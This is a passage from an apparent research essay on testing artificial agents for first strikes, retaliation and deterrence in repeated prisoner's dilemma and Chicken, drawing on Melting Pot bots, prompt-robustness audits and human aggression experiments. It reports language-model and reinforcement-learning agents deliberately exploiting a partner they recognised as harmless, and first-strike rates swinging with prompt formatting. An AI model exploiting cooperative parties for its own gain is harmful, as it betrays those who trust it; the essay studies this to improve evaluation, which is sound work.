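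Within a single round, the model's belief about its partner also tended to change before its choice of move. In one trace from round 14, it chose defection as few as five sentences after identifying its partner. Tirapongprasert and colleagues deleted individual sentences to see what depended on them. Removing the sentence that noted the partner's consistent cooperation changed the model's predictions in the later sentences where its belief settled. This supports the view that recognising a harmless partner helped produce the defection, although the researchers do not claim it was the only cause.

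Pre-emption cannot explain this increase in first strikes. An agent that attacks out of fear should attack less as evidence builds up that its partner is harmless, but this model attacked more, because it was exploiting the partner for the higher payoff. Fear may account for some of the early defections, when the model had less evidence about its partner.

This behaviour shows clearly only against the constant cooperator. After reasoning, the model's probability of defecting averaged about 0.94 against the constant defector and 0.87 against the random player. A tester who saw only those games could easily have concluded that the model was defending itself.

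The first-strike rate also depends on the length of the game. In one game that the paper shows in full, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Its first-strike rate would have been 0% in a seven-round test and 30% in a ten-round test, compared with 77% over the full game. Testers should let the peaceful partner play long enough for an agent to recognise that it is peaceful, and report the first-strike rate separately for each stage of the game.

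The prompt asked the model which action best served its long-run interest, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues score defection against a partner that always cooperates as correct. A developer worried about aggression would score it as incorrect. The result also comes from one model of moderate size, and larger models may behave differently.

As the rounds went by, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector, and the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Reasoning lowered the average probability of cooperating, which is the best move against tit-for-tat, from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer about this partner, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning.

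The prompt causes part of the difficulty because it again showed only the last ten rounds. If the model defects first and tit-for-tat copies it, both can keep defecting for many rounds. After ten such rounds, the prompt no longer includes the original defection, and tit-for-tat looks exactly like a constant defector. Nothing in the prompt then shows that the model started the conflict, so its defections may be genuine retaliation against a partner that was only retaliating against it. Showing the full history would restore this evidence, but Llama 2's drift back to cooperation suggests that a long record can also distort a model's behaviour.

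### The same game with a different prompt

Most of these findings rest on one way of writing the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the rules and payoffs fixed and changed how they presented the game to the model. They extended the work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Each condition had 30 ten-round games.

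The team varied three things. The first was the format of a persona, a short description of the role the model should play. The team used the persona to instruct the model to maximise its long-term payoff and look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behaviour, and wrote it as prose, a bullet list or a table with nearly the same wording. The second was the description of the game, which used neutral terms, moral terms such as "exploit", or the language of risk. The third was the record of past moves, which was a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

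Largest change in cooperation when two copies of a model played each other, in percentage points:

| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Record of past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

(* Not statistically significant.)

Persona format had by far the largest effect on three of the four models. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as prose and in 23.0% when it was a bullet list. DeepSeek V3.2's behavior barely changed, so testing only that model would not have revealed the effect.

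Even the baseline may be unstable. Moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over neutral ones, so its cooperation under neutral terms was at most 80.7%. Yet the same prose persona had produced 98.2% in the other experiment. Either the prompts differed in some other detail, or repeated runs can vary by that much.

These figures mix first strikes with retaliation, because both players were models reacting to each other. The games against a constant cooperator are easier to interpret. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round against this partner with the table persona than with the prose persona. Cooperating with this partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest possible difference. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in essentially every round with the table and essentially none with the prose. With the bullet list, it earned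 1.46 fewer points per round than with the table, which implies a first-strike rate of about 27%.

Changing the persona's format thus moved the first-strike rate across its entire range. Matches between two copies of the model did not reveal this effect. The table persona produced the most first strikes against a peaceful partner, but when two GPT-5.2 agents both had it in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, they cooperated in 97.0% of rounds, almost as often as with the prose persona.

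This is puzzling, because two agents that cooperate 97% of the time show each other almost the same moves as a constant cooperator would, and in round 1 neither has seen any moves. The partner's behaviour therefore cannot explain the difference. The wording of the record might, since it uses "opponent" for a scripted partner and "other agent" for another model, but nobody has tested this. Until someone does, self-play can substitute for a peaceful partner only if both tests use exactly the same prompt.

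Error handling can also make a model appear to strike first. In both audits, if a model twice failed to give a readable answer, the program recorded a defection. The team did this to avoid discarding games, which is reasonable in a study of overall cooperation. But in a test for aggression, it would count a formatting mistake as an attack, so the tester should mark such rounds as missing.

Neither audit includes a partner that defects exactly once, so they do not show whether the prompt affects retaliation as much as it affects first strikes. GPT-4's response to being told that its partner could make mistakes suggests that the prompt can affect both equally.

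## Partners that stop attacking when punished

Partners that follow a fixed list of moves cannot show whether retaliation deters attacks. Melting Pot 2.0 also includes background players that change their behaviour when the agent punishes them. These players appear in two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both attack. In Chicken, the peaceful move is called dove and the attack hawk.

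| Outcome of an encounter | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3 each | 3 each |
| One attacks | Attacker 5, other 0 | Attacker 5, other 2 |
| Both attack | 1 each | 0 each |

### How collected resources become an attack

Players choose between strategies by walking around a small map and collecting resources. Green resources stand for cooperation or dove, and red ones stand for defection or hawk. Either player can start an encounter by firing a beam at the other. The game then compares the two inventories, rewards both players and resets the inventories. The harm depends on what the players have collected, so firing the beam is not an attack in these games, and counting shots would only measure how often the players met.

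Agapiou and colleagues turn an inventory into a mixed strategy, meaning a set of weights on the available moves. If a player holds *ρᵢ* resources of type *i*, the weight on that move is

*vᵢ* = *ρᵢ* / Σ*ρⱼ*,

where the sum runs over all types. Each inventory starts with one resource of each colour. A player that collects five red resources therefore holds six red and one green, and its weight on defection is 6/7, or 86%. With five green resources instead, the weight is 14%. A player that collects nothing is at 50%. Nobody can cooperate or defect completely.

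The payoffs blend in the same way. If a player's red share is *d* and its partner's is *e*, the player earns

3(1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) + 5*d*(1 − *e*) + *de*

in the prisoner's dilemma. A larger red share always raises the player's own payoff and lowers its partner's, so defection is a matter of degree, and the tester has to decide how much of it counts as an attack. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, use the larger share. Under that rule, an inventory of four red and three green counts as a defection just as much as one of six red and one green, and an untouched inventory is a tie.

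The choice of threshold matters more because either player can start the encounter. A partner planning to collect five red resources may have only one when the agent fires, so its red share is 67% instead of 86%. Two agents facing the same persistent defector can therefore receive provocations of different strength because one fires sooner. The tester should record both players' red shares at every encounter and check that the results hold at several thresholds.

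Players also cannot see each other's inventories. They can watch what the other picks up nearby, or work backwards from their reward *r*, since the formula above gives

*e* = (3 + 2*d* − *r*) / (3 + *d*).

Cross and colleagues use a language model to estimate the partner's inventory from the reward, so a wrong estimate could lead their agent to punish a partner that had cooperated. The agents in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2018) instead respond only to their own past rewards. Such an agent might treat a poor reward as a provocation even when its own inventory was partly to blame.

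### What each partner can reveal

Both games use the same set of background players, which fall into groups according to what they test.

| Background player | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | First strikes |
| Always defects | Retaliation, and whether the agent gives up when it has no effect |
| One of the above, chosen at random | Whether the agent finds out what its partner is like before attacking |
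| Cooperates for a while, then defects | First strikes during the peace, then retaliation for a betrayal |
| Grim trigger, after one or two defections by the agent | First strikes, and whether the agent tests its partner's patience |
| Tit-for-tat | Whether the agent keeps the peace with a partner that copies it |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional mistakes | Forgiveness |
| Defects, but turns to tit-for-tat if punished (with or without mistakes) | Deterrence |

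Persistence is hard to measure with this set of partners because none of them attacks exactly once and then cooperates whatever the agent does. The tit-for-tat partner with mistakes comes closest, but its defections stay isolated only if the agent doesn't retaliate.

The grim triggers are useful for finding first strikes because they are designed not to defect first. If one of them is defecting, the agent has probably attacked it. The agent cannot tell in advance whether its partner will tolerate one defection or none. Agapiou and colleagues therefore recommend cooperating with both kinds, although defecting once against the more tolerant kind would benefit the agent.

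These players are neural networks. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) explains how designers train a bot to follow simple goals and then link the goals with short scripts. Before using a bot, they run 10 to 30 episodes with other bots to check that it behaves as intended. The script fixes what the bot tries to collect, but the bot may pick up something else on the way or meet the agent before it has finished collecting. A "constant cooperator" can therefore have a fairly even inventory when it meets the agent, which is another reason to record what each partner actually held.

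### Rewinding the episode

Deterrence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If a partner attacks less after the agent retaliates, it may have been about to stop anyway. If it attacks more, it may have been planning to. To find out, a tester can copy the episode just after a provocation and play it forward twice. In one branch the tester makes the agent retaliate at the next encounter, and in the other the tester makes it cooperate. The deterrent effect of that retaliation is

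*D* = (partner's later attacks after restraint) − (partner's later attacks after retaliation).

A positive *D* means retaliation deterred the partner, and a negative *D* means it led to more attacks, which is one form of escalation. The tester can check for the other form, a response harsher than the provocation, by comparing the two red shares, without a second branch.

The end of an encounter is a convenient time to make the copy, because both inventories have just been reset. The copy must include both players' memories as well as the map. Setting the agent's inventory directly at the next encounter is also best, because having it fetch red resources in one branch and green ones in the other would change where it goes and what its partner sees. Because the bots behave partly at random, the tester needs to run many copies of each branch.

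Suppose the partner has just defected against a cooperating agent in the prisoner's dilemma. The tester forces the agent's next move as a reply, then makes the agent cooperate for four more encounters. The table uses pure cooperation and defection, and it assumes that one reply is enough to reform the exploiter. To make a tit-for-tat or grim trigger partner provoke the agent, the tester overrides one of the partner's moves.

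| Partner | Later attacks after restraint | Later attacks after retaliation | *D* | Effect of retaliation on agent's payoff | Effect on partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 4 | 4 | 0 | +1 | −4 |
| Reforms if punished | 4 | 1 | 3 | +10 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grim trigger, one strike | 0 | 4 | −4 | −10 | +5 |
| Grim trigger, two strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −3 |

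The constant defector gives a *D* of zero however the agent punishes it. A tester using only this partner might conclude that the agent's retaliation was pointless, when no retaliation could have worked. The reforming exploiter can show a difference because its later moves depend on whether the agent punished it. It still attacks once more after the punishment because it begins tit-for-tat by copying the agent's retaliation.

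The same reply does harm when the partner's defection was a mistake. Tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation anyway, so retaliation makes both players lose a point and provokes an extra attack. Retaliating against the one-strike grim trigger ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Whether retaliation deters or escalates therefore depends on the partner as well as the agent, so a single value of *D* cannot describe an agent's character.

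Each player's payoff is worth reporting separately, because adding the payoffs together can make exploitation look better than peace. In Chicken, when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove earns 2, for a total of 7, while two doves earn only 6 between them.

The tester must also decide what the agent does after the forced reply. Making it cooperate isolates the effect of one punishment. Letting it play freely shows what its own policy achieves, which can be quite different. For example, if the agent always defects, the reforming exploiter will switch to tit-for-tat after the punishment and then copy the agent's defections until the episode ends. Neither the agent's observations nor a count of the partner's attacks would then reveal that the punishment had worked.

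Even with both versions, branching misses part of deterrence. A partner may behave well because it expects to be punished otherwise, as the agents that trained with a fixed probability of punishment learned to do. Melting Pot's background players do not learn and begin each game without knowing how the agent will respond, so they can only react to punishment they have already received.

### What retaliation costs the agent

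When the partner defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent earns 1 if it also defects and 0 if it cooperates. An agent that cares only about its next payoff would defect, as would one that wants to reform its partner or one that wants revenge. This game is therefore poorly suited to identifying an agent's motive.

Chicken separates punishment from short-run self-interest, because an agent facing a hawk earns 2 points by playing dove and 0 by playing hawk. An agent that cares only about the next encounter would therefore give in. With mixed inventories, attacking back lowers the agent's payoff whenever the partner's hawk share is above one half, which makes one half a natural threshold for provocation in this game. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the partner's mix.

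Over a longer period, punishment can benefit the agent. Suppose a single hawk reply makes the exploiter switch to tit-for-tat, starting by copying that hawk move. The agent does best by playing dove at the next encounter and alternating from then on, as Agapiou and colleagues recommend.

Payoffs in Chicken from the encounter in which the agent first replies (running total in brackets):

| Agent's policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
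|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish once, then alternate | 0 (0) | 2 (2) | 5 (7) | 2 (9) | 5 (14) |
| Punish once, then always play dove | 0 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (5) | 3 (8) | 3 (11) |
| Never punish | 2 (2) | 2 (4) | 2 (6) | 2 (8) | 2 (10) |

An agent that punishes and then alternates is ahead from the third encounter. One that punishes and then stays peaceful catches up at the fourth and is ahead from the fifth. In practice the agent loses less by punishing, because inventories are never pure. If both players collect five resources each time, the agent loses about 1 point instead of 2 when it plays hawk against a hawk, and it is ahead by the third encounter whether it then alternates or stays peaceful.

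The calculation depends on how much punishment the partner needs. Agapiou and colleagues write only that it switches "if punished", without giving a number of replies or a minimum red share. A tester should look up the threshold in the bot's code, in Google DeepMind's public *Melting Pot* repository, before interpreting the results. The alternating agent gets ahead only at the sixth encounter if the partner needs two hawk replies, or the ninth if it needs three. Trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters per episode, so punishment would still easily be worthwhile. But an agent that tried it once and gave up would seem to have failed at deterrence, when it had stopped too early.

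Since punishment earns more in the long run, an agent that accepts the immediate loss may just be patient and selfish. Comparing its play against the reforming exploiter and the constant hawk helps test this. Both opponents aim for the same resources until the agent punishes them, so it has little evidence of which one it faces. An agent that punishes for later gain should try a few hawk replies and give up if nothing changes. It loses 6 points over three failed attempts. An agent that keeps playing hawk for 50 encounters earns nothing, when playing dove would have earned 100, so later gain no longer explains its behaviour.

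The explanation is less certain. The agent may be vengeful, or it may have trained with partners that were slow to stop attacking when punished. It may also be unable to play anything but hawk, which the tester can check by pairing it with a partner that always plays dove or one that plays tit-for-tat. Experiments with people can separate revenge from deterrence more directly by using punishment that the offender never learns of.

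The agent's behavior after the partner reforms is also informative, but in Chicken it can be misread. If the two players alternate playing hawk against dove, each averages 3.5 points, compared with 3 under mutual peace. But whenever the agent takes its turn as hawk, the partner gets 1 point less than under mutual peace, so the move looks like a renewed attack on a partner that has reformed.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

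After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns attacking. In the prisoner's dilemma, each then alternates between earning 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5, compared with 3 if both had kept cooperating. In Chicken, the same turn-taking benefits both players. A log of alternating attacks is therefore not enough to tell whether the pattern hurts or helps the players without knowing the payoffs.

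A second mistake can make the feud permanent. Melting Pot's noisy tit-for-tat partner sometimes defects when it should cooperate. Suppose it does so 10% of the time (the true rate may differ) and the agent plays strict tit-for-tat. On average, the first mistake comes at the tenth encounter, and the players then take turns defecting. While they do, the partner is due to cooperate at every other encounter. If it defects by mistake on one of those turns, both players defect at once, and each then copies the other's defection. Mistakes only turn cooperation into defection, so the players never return to cooperating. On average, this mutual defection starts at encounter 29, and each player earns 1 point per encounter for the rest of the game.

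The agent could have avoided all of this by cooperating after the first mistake. Tit-for-tat would then have had no defection to copy, and the agent would have lost 3 points only once.

However, an agent that forgives too often can be exploited. Let *g* be the probability that the agent forgives a defection. A partner that defects once and then cooperates earns 5 at the first encounter and an average of 3*g* at the next, compared with 6 for cooperating both times, so it earns more by defecting if *g* is more than one third. A partner that always defects earns an average of 1 + 4*g* per encounter after the first, compared with 3 for cooperating, so constant defection earns more if *g* is more than one half.

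An agent can also make its forgiveness depend on the pattern of attacks. Tit for two tats, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* lists among the standard strategies, cooperates unless its partner defects twice in a row. It ignores an isolated mistake and punishes the exploiter from the third encounter, but a partner can defect every other time without being punished. Omega tit-for-tat retaliates normally but tracks a measure of deadlock, and when that passes a threshold it cooperates to break the cycle. The version in the open-source library Axelrod looks for alternating defections and has a default threshold of three. Omega tit-for-tat came second when researchers repeated Robert Axelrod's tournament in 2005.

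The retaliation rate and persistence do not reveal a feud, because both players score the same on these measures as any other tit-for-tat player. A tester can learn more by measuring how often the agent cooperates after an isolated defection by the noisy partner, and how many encounters pass before both players are cooperating again.

This measure should be reported with the result for the reforming exploiter. An agent that forgives every defection will do well with the noisy partner but never reform the exploiter, while one that punishes every defection will do the reverse. To handle both, an agent has to use what happened before the defection, because the exploiter defects from the start, whereas the noisy partner usually defects after a period of cooperation.

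### What the published scores show

Cross and colleagues tested several agents against all ten background players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their own agent, Hypothetical Minds, uses GPT-4 to propose explanations of its partner's strategy, keeps those that predict the partner's next choice, and plans accordingly. ReAct, a simpler agent built on the same model, reasons and acts without proposing and testing such explanations. OPRE is a reinforcement learning method, and its scores come from the Melting Pot 2.0 paper of 2022. These systems are old (the version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023), but their scores are a good example of what readers can and cannot learn from a reward table.

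Average reward per episode in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 78.7 | 77.3 | 102.5 |
| Always defects | 21.9 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Grim trigger, one strike | 31.6 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| Grim trigger, two strikes | 27.8 | 30.7 | 38.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 46.7 | 41.9 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
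| Reforms to tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| Reforms to noisy tit-for-tat | 45.3 | 36.6 | 46.7 |

Hypothetical Minds earned about twice as much from the partner that reforms as from the one that always defects. This fits Cross and colleagues' report that the agent defected until the partner changed and then cooperated again, which they call "corrective punishment". They also attribute the agent's result with tit-for-tat to its forgiveness, and report that the simpler language-model agents repeatedly fell into cycles of alternating defection.

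OPRE earned nearly as much from the partner that reforms, 38.7 against 42.1, but probably in a very different way. If both players collect five resources before each encounter, mutual cooperation is worth 2.84 points to each and mutual defection 1.41. An agent that restored cooperation should therefore earn up to twice what it earns from a constant defector, but OPRE earned only 12% more. Its scores with tit-for-tat and both grim triggers are also close to its score with the constant defector, as they would be if it defected almost all the time and its partners retaliated. If so, OPRE punished the exploiter only as a side effect of defecting and never took advantage of the reform.

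The result with the constant cooperator supports the same conclusion. With five-resource inventories, an agent that always defects should earn 2.96 times as much from a cooperator as from a defector, and OPRE earned 2.97 times as much. The closeness of this match must be partly luck, because rewards also depend on how quickly a player collects resources and how many encounters it has. Cross and colleagues say that OPRE may just be a more efficient collector, and that an agent can score well in this game by always defecting. Still, OPRE has the highest average over the ten partners, and it quite likely attacked every peaceful partner it met.

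Hypothetical Minds may have struck first too. An agent that never struck first should earn about as much against the one-strike grim trigger as against tit-for-tat. Hypothetical Minds earned 31.6 against the grim trigger and 52.5 against tit-for-tat, which suggests that it set off the grim trigger fairly early. This may have been accidental, because Cross and colleagues explain that the program that moves their agent sometimes cannot reach its target without picking up other resources on the way. A few unwanted red resources could have pushed the inventory past the partner's threshold, and the partner would have responded as it would to a deliberate attack.

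The agent's record with the constant cooperator is harder to explain as accidental. It earned 1.5 times as much from that partner as from tit-for-tat. Had it cooperated with both, the two scores should be similar. Defecting against the cooperator would raise its payoff per encounter by a factor of 1.47. Hypothetical Minds may have forgiven tit-for-tat, which could retaliate, while exploiting the cooperator, which could not. Counting red and green resources at each encounter would show whether it did, since rewards alone don't show how often the players met. Each language-model agent's score is also an average of only five episodes.

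Agapiou and colleagues' scores for Chicken would be more useful for studying punishment, because attacking a hawk lowers an agent's reward in that game. But their learning curves show the average reward against each partner, not how often the agent played hawk. For their summary, they rescale rewards so that 0 and 1 mark the worst and best agents, then average over all the scenarios in a game. The agents meant to set the top of the scale train directly on the test scenario to maximise their own reward. Against a constant dove or a constant cooperator, such an agent does best by attacking every time, so a score near 1 with a harmless partner would usually mean a first-strike rate close to 100%.

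The public contest that Trivedi and colleagues ran in 2023, which used an eight-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, also ranked teams by the reward their own agents earned. In the final, 8 of the 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline. Under this scoring, teams rank higher when their agents adapt well to strangers, whether by deterring attackers or by finding partners that will not retaliate.

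## Human laboratory tasks that control provocation

Psychologists used scripted co-players to study people long before anyone built them for artificial agents. Their most common laboratory measure of adult aggression comes from a game Taylor introduced in 1967, in which participants believe that they and an opponent can hurt each other. The opponent doesn't exist, so the tester controls the timing and strength of each provocation.

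### Noise blasts from a fictitious opponent

Taylor's participants gave electric shocks. Most researchers now use noise. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, describe a free online version that works like this:

1. The participant hears that she is playing a reaction-time game against another person.
2. Before each trial, she sets the volume and duration of a noise blast, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The maximum is 100 decibels for five seconds.
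3. A rectangle changes from yellow to red, and she clicks it as fast as she can.
4. If she wins, she believes that her opponent hears her blast. If she loses, she hears the blast that the opponent supposedly chose.

The computer fixes the winner of each trial and the opponent's settings in advance, except that a participant who takes more than two seconds always loses.

In the first trial, the participant chooses her settings before the opponent has done anything, so some researchers use that trial alone to measure unprovoked aggression, as Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) explain in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*. One trial provides very little data, but Lobbestael's team get more from a 30-trial version in which the opponent chooses zero for the first six trials. The participant loses two of these trials but hears no blast. The first blast comes at the end of trial 7, so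 the tester has seven settings made before any provocation.

The silent losses also help test for pre-emption. A participant who attacks out of fear should choose milder blasts after the first silent loss, in trial 4. A participant who just wants to win has less reason to lower the volume. According to the instructions, the noise could affect her opponent's performance on the next trial, so a loud blast may be a competitive tactic.

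Cherek and colleagues designed the Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm, in which an attack brings no direct profit, unlike defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Millisecond's *Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm (PSAP)* describes a participant who earns points worth money while a fictitious competitor takes some of them. She believes that the competitor keeps what it takes, but she can't keep the points she takes from it. She may still take them to discourage further theft.

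Even the first trial of Taylor's game can follow a provocation outside the game. *Aggression in Women*, a review of this research, notes that experimenters may first give participants negative feedback on an essay, or have someone ignore or reject them. In one of the three experiments that Elson's team reanalysed, participants played a football video game against a confederate, who mocked some of them, and then believed they were playing the noise game against the same man. A loud first blast could be retaliation for the mockery. Testers of artificial agents have the same problem if an agent remembers earlier episodes, so the record of who harmed whom should start when the players first meet.

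### How much of the aggression is a response?

Elson and colleagues estimated how closely participants followed their opponent. For each person, they used the results of one trial to predict that person's settings in the next. In an experiment with 214 participants, these predictions explained 39% of the variance in volume and 32% in duration.

Those figures may overstate the response. The opponent's blasts grew louder over the game, so a participant who turned up the volume for another reason, such as boredom, would also seem to be reacting. In a second experiment, with 84 participants, the opponent's settings came in random order and the figures fell to 13% and 16%. A regression with three predictors and 24 observations explains about 13% of the variance by chance. If the published figures do not correct for this, participants in that experiment hardly responded to the latest blast. A third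 experiment gave 41%, but from only four or five usable trials per person.

If a partner's attacks steadily increase during a test, it is hard to tell whether the agent is retaliating or its behavior is changing over time. Randomizing the order of attack levels helps, as does a comparison group whose partner never attacks.

Lobbestael and colleagues compared average settings before and after the first provocation in 423 people. The two averages correlated at 0.61, so they shared about 37% of their variance. People who attacked more before provocation also tended to attack more after it, but one score was a poor substitute for the other. A factor analysis, which groups measurements that vary together, put the first seven trials in one group and the remaining 23 in another.

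This supports scoring the two periods separately, but it does not prove that provocation caused the split. Everyone received the first blast at the same point, so the groups also separate early trials from late ones. The 25-trial version has only two settings before the first blast, and the analysis of that version found a single group.

Participants' own accounts give some further support. In the experiment with 214 people, those who said they wanted to retaliate or to control the opponent's responses chose stronger blasts on average over the whole game, but not in the first trial, when they had nothing to retaliate for.

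### When the mildest choice is still an attack

Some versions of the noise game have a scale from 1 to 10, with no zero. If the lowest setting produces an audible blast, every participant has to attack in every trial, so the first-strike rate is 100% by design. The tester can compare how strongly participants attack but can't tell whether they would have attacked if given the choice.

*Hit or Run* makes a broader objection to both Taylor's game and the point-subtraction task. People in hostile situations outside the laboratory can usually walk away, but these tasks largely limit them to choosing how aggressively to act. The paper introduces a game in which they can also withdraw.

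Lobbestael's team include a zero and explicitly tell participants they may use it. Elson's team are sceptical of zeros because zeros can distort an average. They would rather keep the scale from 1 to 10 and add other peaceful options, such as communicating with the opponent or leaving the game. I think the zero is worth keeping for measuring first strikes. The tester can avoid the distortion by reporting how often participants attack separately from how strong their attacks are.

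Lobbestael's team excluded 17 of their original 620 participants for choosing 0 on every trial or 10 on every trial, which is reasonable in a study of how settings vary together. In a test of artificial agents, the same rule would exclude agents that never attack and agents that always attack with full force, which would be the two clearest results.

### Thirteen ways to score one game

A participant in a 25-trial game produces 50 numbers, which researchers must turn into a measure of aggression. Elson's team found at least 13 ways of doing so in published work, including average volume, volume multiplied by duration, and the number of very loud blasts. They applied these methods to their own data to see whether the choice affected the conclusion.

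It did in the experiment with 84 people. Half had just played a violent version of a shooting game, and the other half had played a version with a toy gun that fired tennis balls.

| Score | Violent-game players compared with the others | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loud settings (8 to 10) | More | < 0.001 |
| Number of quiet settings (1 to 3) | More | 0.002 |
| Average volume | No significant difference | 0.074 |
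| Volume in the first trial | No significant difference | 0.779 |

Players of violent games chose both loud and quiet blasts more often, but this did not show in the average. A researcher could therefore report that violent games increase aggression by counting loud blasts, or that they reduce it by counting quiet ones. Most of the other scores would show no effect.

If a treatment has no effect, testing 13 independent scores would still produce at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold about 49% of the time. The real scores overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Lobbestael and colleagues cite a later count by Elson, who found 157 scoring methods in 130 publications.

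*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the task's flexibility, arguing that different hypotheses need different versions and analyses. I agree that a study of first strikes should not use the same score as a study of retaliation, but researchers can choose the score that fits their hypothesis before they see the data. *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* (2018) did this in two studies, with 177 and 167 participants, by registering the plan in advance and using a standard version of the task.

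Testers of artificial agents have just as much freedom in how they score attacks. They decide how large a red share counts as defection, how many rounds the agent has to retaliate, what to do with unreadable answers and which episodes to discard. They should write down these rules before the agent under test plays. They can try the rules out on tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player, whose behaviour is already known. A score fixed in advance can still be a poor one, so it is also useful to publish the round-by-round record and the results other scores would have given.

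### Punishment that the offender never learns of

A well-chosen score can show that someone retaliates, but not whether they want to deter or to hurt back, because an ordinary punishment does both. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated the two motives by hiding some punishments from the people who received them.

The game has a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each start with 5 Swiss francs and can entrust the money to the trustee, who receives two to six times its value. The trustee then returns 0%, 25% or 50% to one of them, and a computer decides how much the other gets back. Finally, the punisher receives another 5 francs and can spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payoff by two francs for each franc spent.

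In the open condition, the trustee receives a message saying whether the punisher reduced the payoff. In the hidden condition, the trustee gets no message and can't work this out from the final payment, because the experimenters don't reveal how much money the trustee first received or how much the computer gave away.

Hidden punishment cannot deter the trustee, who does not know about it. Someone who punishes only to deter should therefore spend nothing on it, while someone who wants to hurt back should still pay for it.

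A third possibility is that the punisher just dislikes seeing the trustee end up with more money. To check for this, Crockett's team included games in which the computer made all the trustee's decisions, so the trustee was just as rich but had done nothing wrong.

Does the punisher spend more after a low return than after a fair one?

| Motive | Open punishment | Hidden punishment | Computer chose the return |
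|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Hurting back | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers recruited 111 men as punishers. Each had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment, and each played 54 games, all with different people. The trustees were real people who had made their choices earlier, so the researchers could give every punisher the same set of games without deceiving anyone.

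The punishers spent more to punish trustees who had treated them unfairly, even when the punishment was hidden. The effect of the trustee's return on spending, measured by Cohen's *d* (where 0.8 is conventionally large), was 0.74 with hidden punishment and 0.99 with open punishment. When punishment was hidden, punishers also spent more if the trustee had chosen the return than if the computer had (*d* = 0.63), so envy or spite cannot fully explain the result. When the bystander was the victim, the effect on hidden spending was weaker (*d* = 0.47) and just short of statistical significance.

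This is good evidence that some people will pay to hurt an offender when doing so can't change the offender's behaviour. The extra spending on open punishment is harder to interpret. It fits a wish to deter, but as Crockett and colleagues point out, a punisher may also want the offender to feel bad about being punished.

The punishers' stated motives differed from what their behavior suggested. On average, they rated revenge at 1.75 out of 5 and deterrence at 3.06. Their revenge ratings had almost no correlation with how much they spent on hidden punishment of deliberate unfairness (*r* = 0.02). If people report their own vengeful motives this poorly, a tester should be wary of relying on a language model's own explanation to determine why it attacked.

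### Hiding a punishment from an artificial agent's partner

Rewinding an episode can show whether an agent's retaliation deters its partner. Hidden punishment tests whether the agent retaliates only when deterrence is possible. To copy the experiment, a tester must give the agent a harmful act that the partner cannot detect or respond to.

In most of the games so far, a player can tell what its partner did and respond. It notices when a beam freezes it, and in a matrix game it can work out its partner's move from its own reward. One solution is to let the agent give up some of its own reward to deduct points from the partner's final score after the partner's last move. The points should have no other use, because taking food or health would also weaken the partner. The partner must not train on the final score, or it could adapt to the punishment in later episodes.

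An act hidden from the offender must also be hidden from other players, because it could still deter those who see it. *Punishment*, a review of why animals and people punish, distinguishes between deterring the offender and deterring anyone else who might do the same.

The agent also has to understand that the punishment is hidden. A language model can read the rules and take a quiz, as Crockett's participants did. It is harder to ensure this understanding in an agent that learns only by trial and error. If it practises hidden punishment for long enough, it will stop, because punishing reduces its reward and never earns any back. Without practice, it may punish out of habit, not having learned that this case is different. The tester could first teach it what the "hidden" signal means in a game without punishment, such as one about sending gifts, and offer hidden punishment for the first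 time in the test.

If the agent then punishes openly but not in secret, its retaliation depends on the partner finding out, as deterrence requires. If it punishes in both conditions, the tester still needs games equivalent to the computer's decisions, in which the agent loses the same number of points by accident and the partner gains them. An agent that also punishes the partner after an accident is not responding to what the partner did.

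### Reactive and proactive aggression

Psychologists also classify aggression by what drives it. Reactive aggression is an angry, impulsive response to a provocation or a perceived threat. Proactive aggression is planned and serves a goal, such as getting food or status. Either type can be a first strike or retaliation.

| | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
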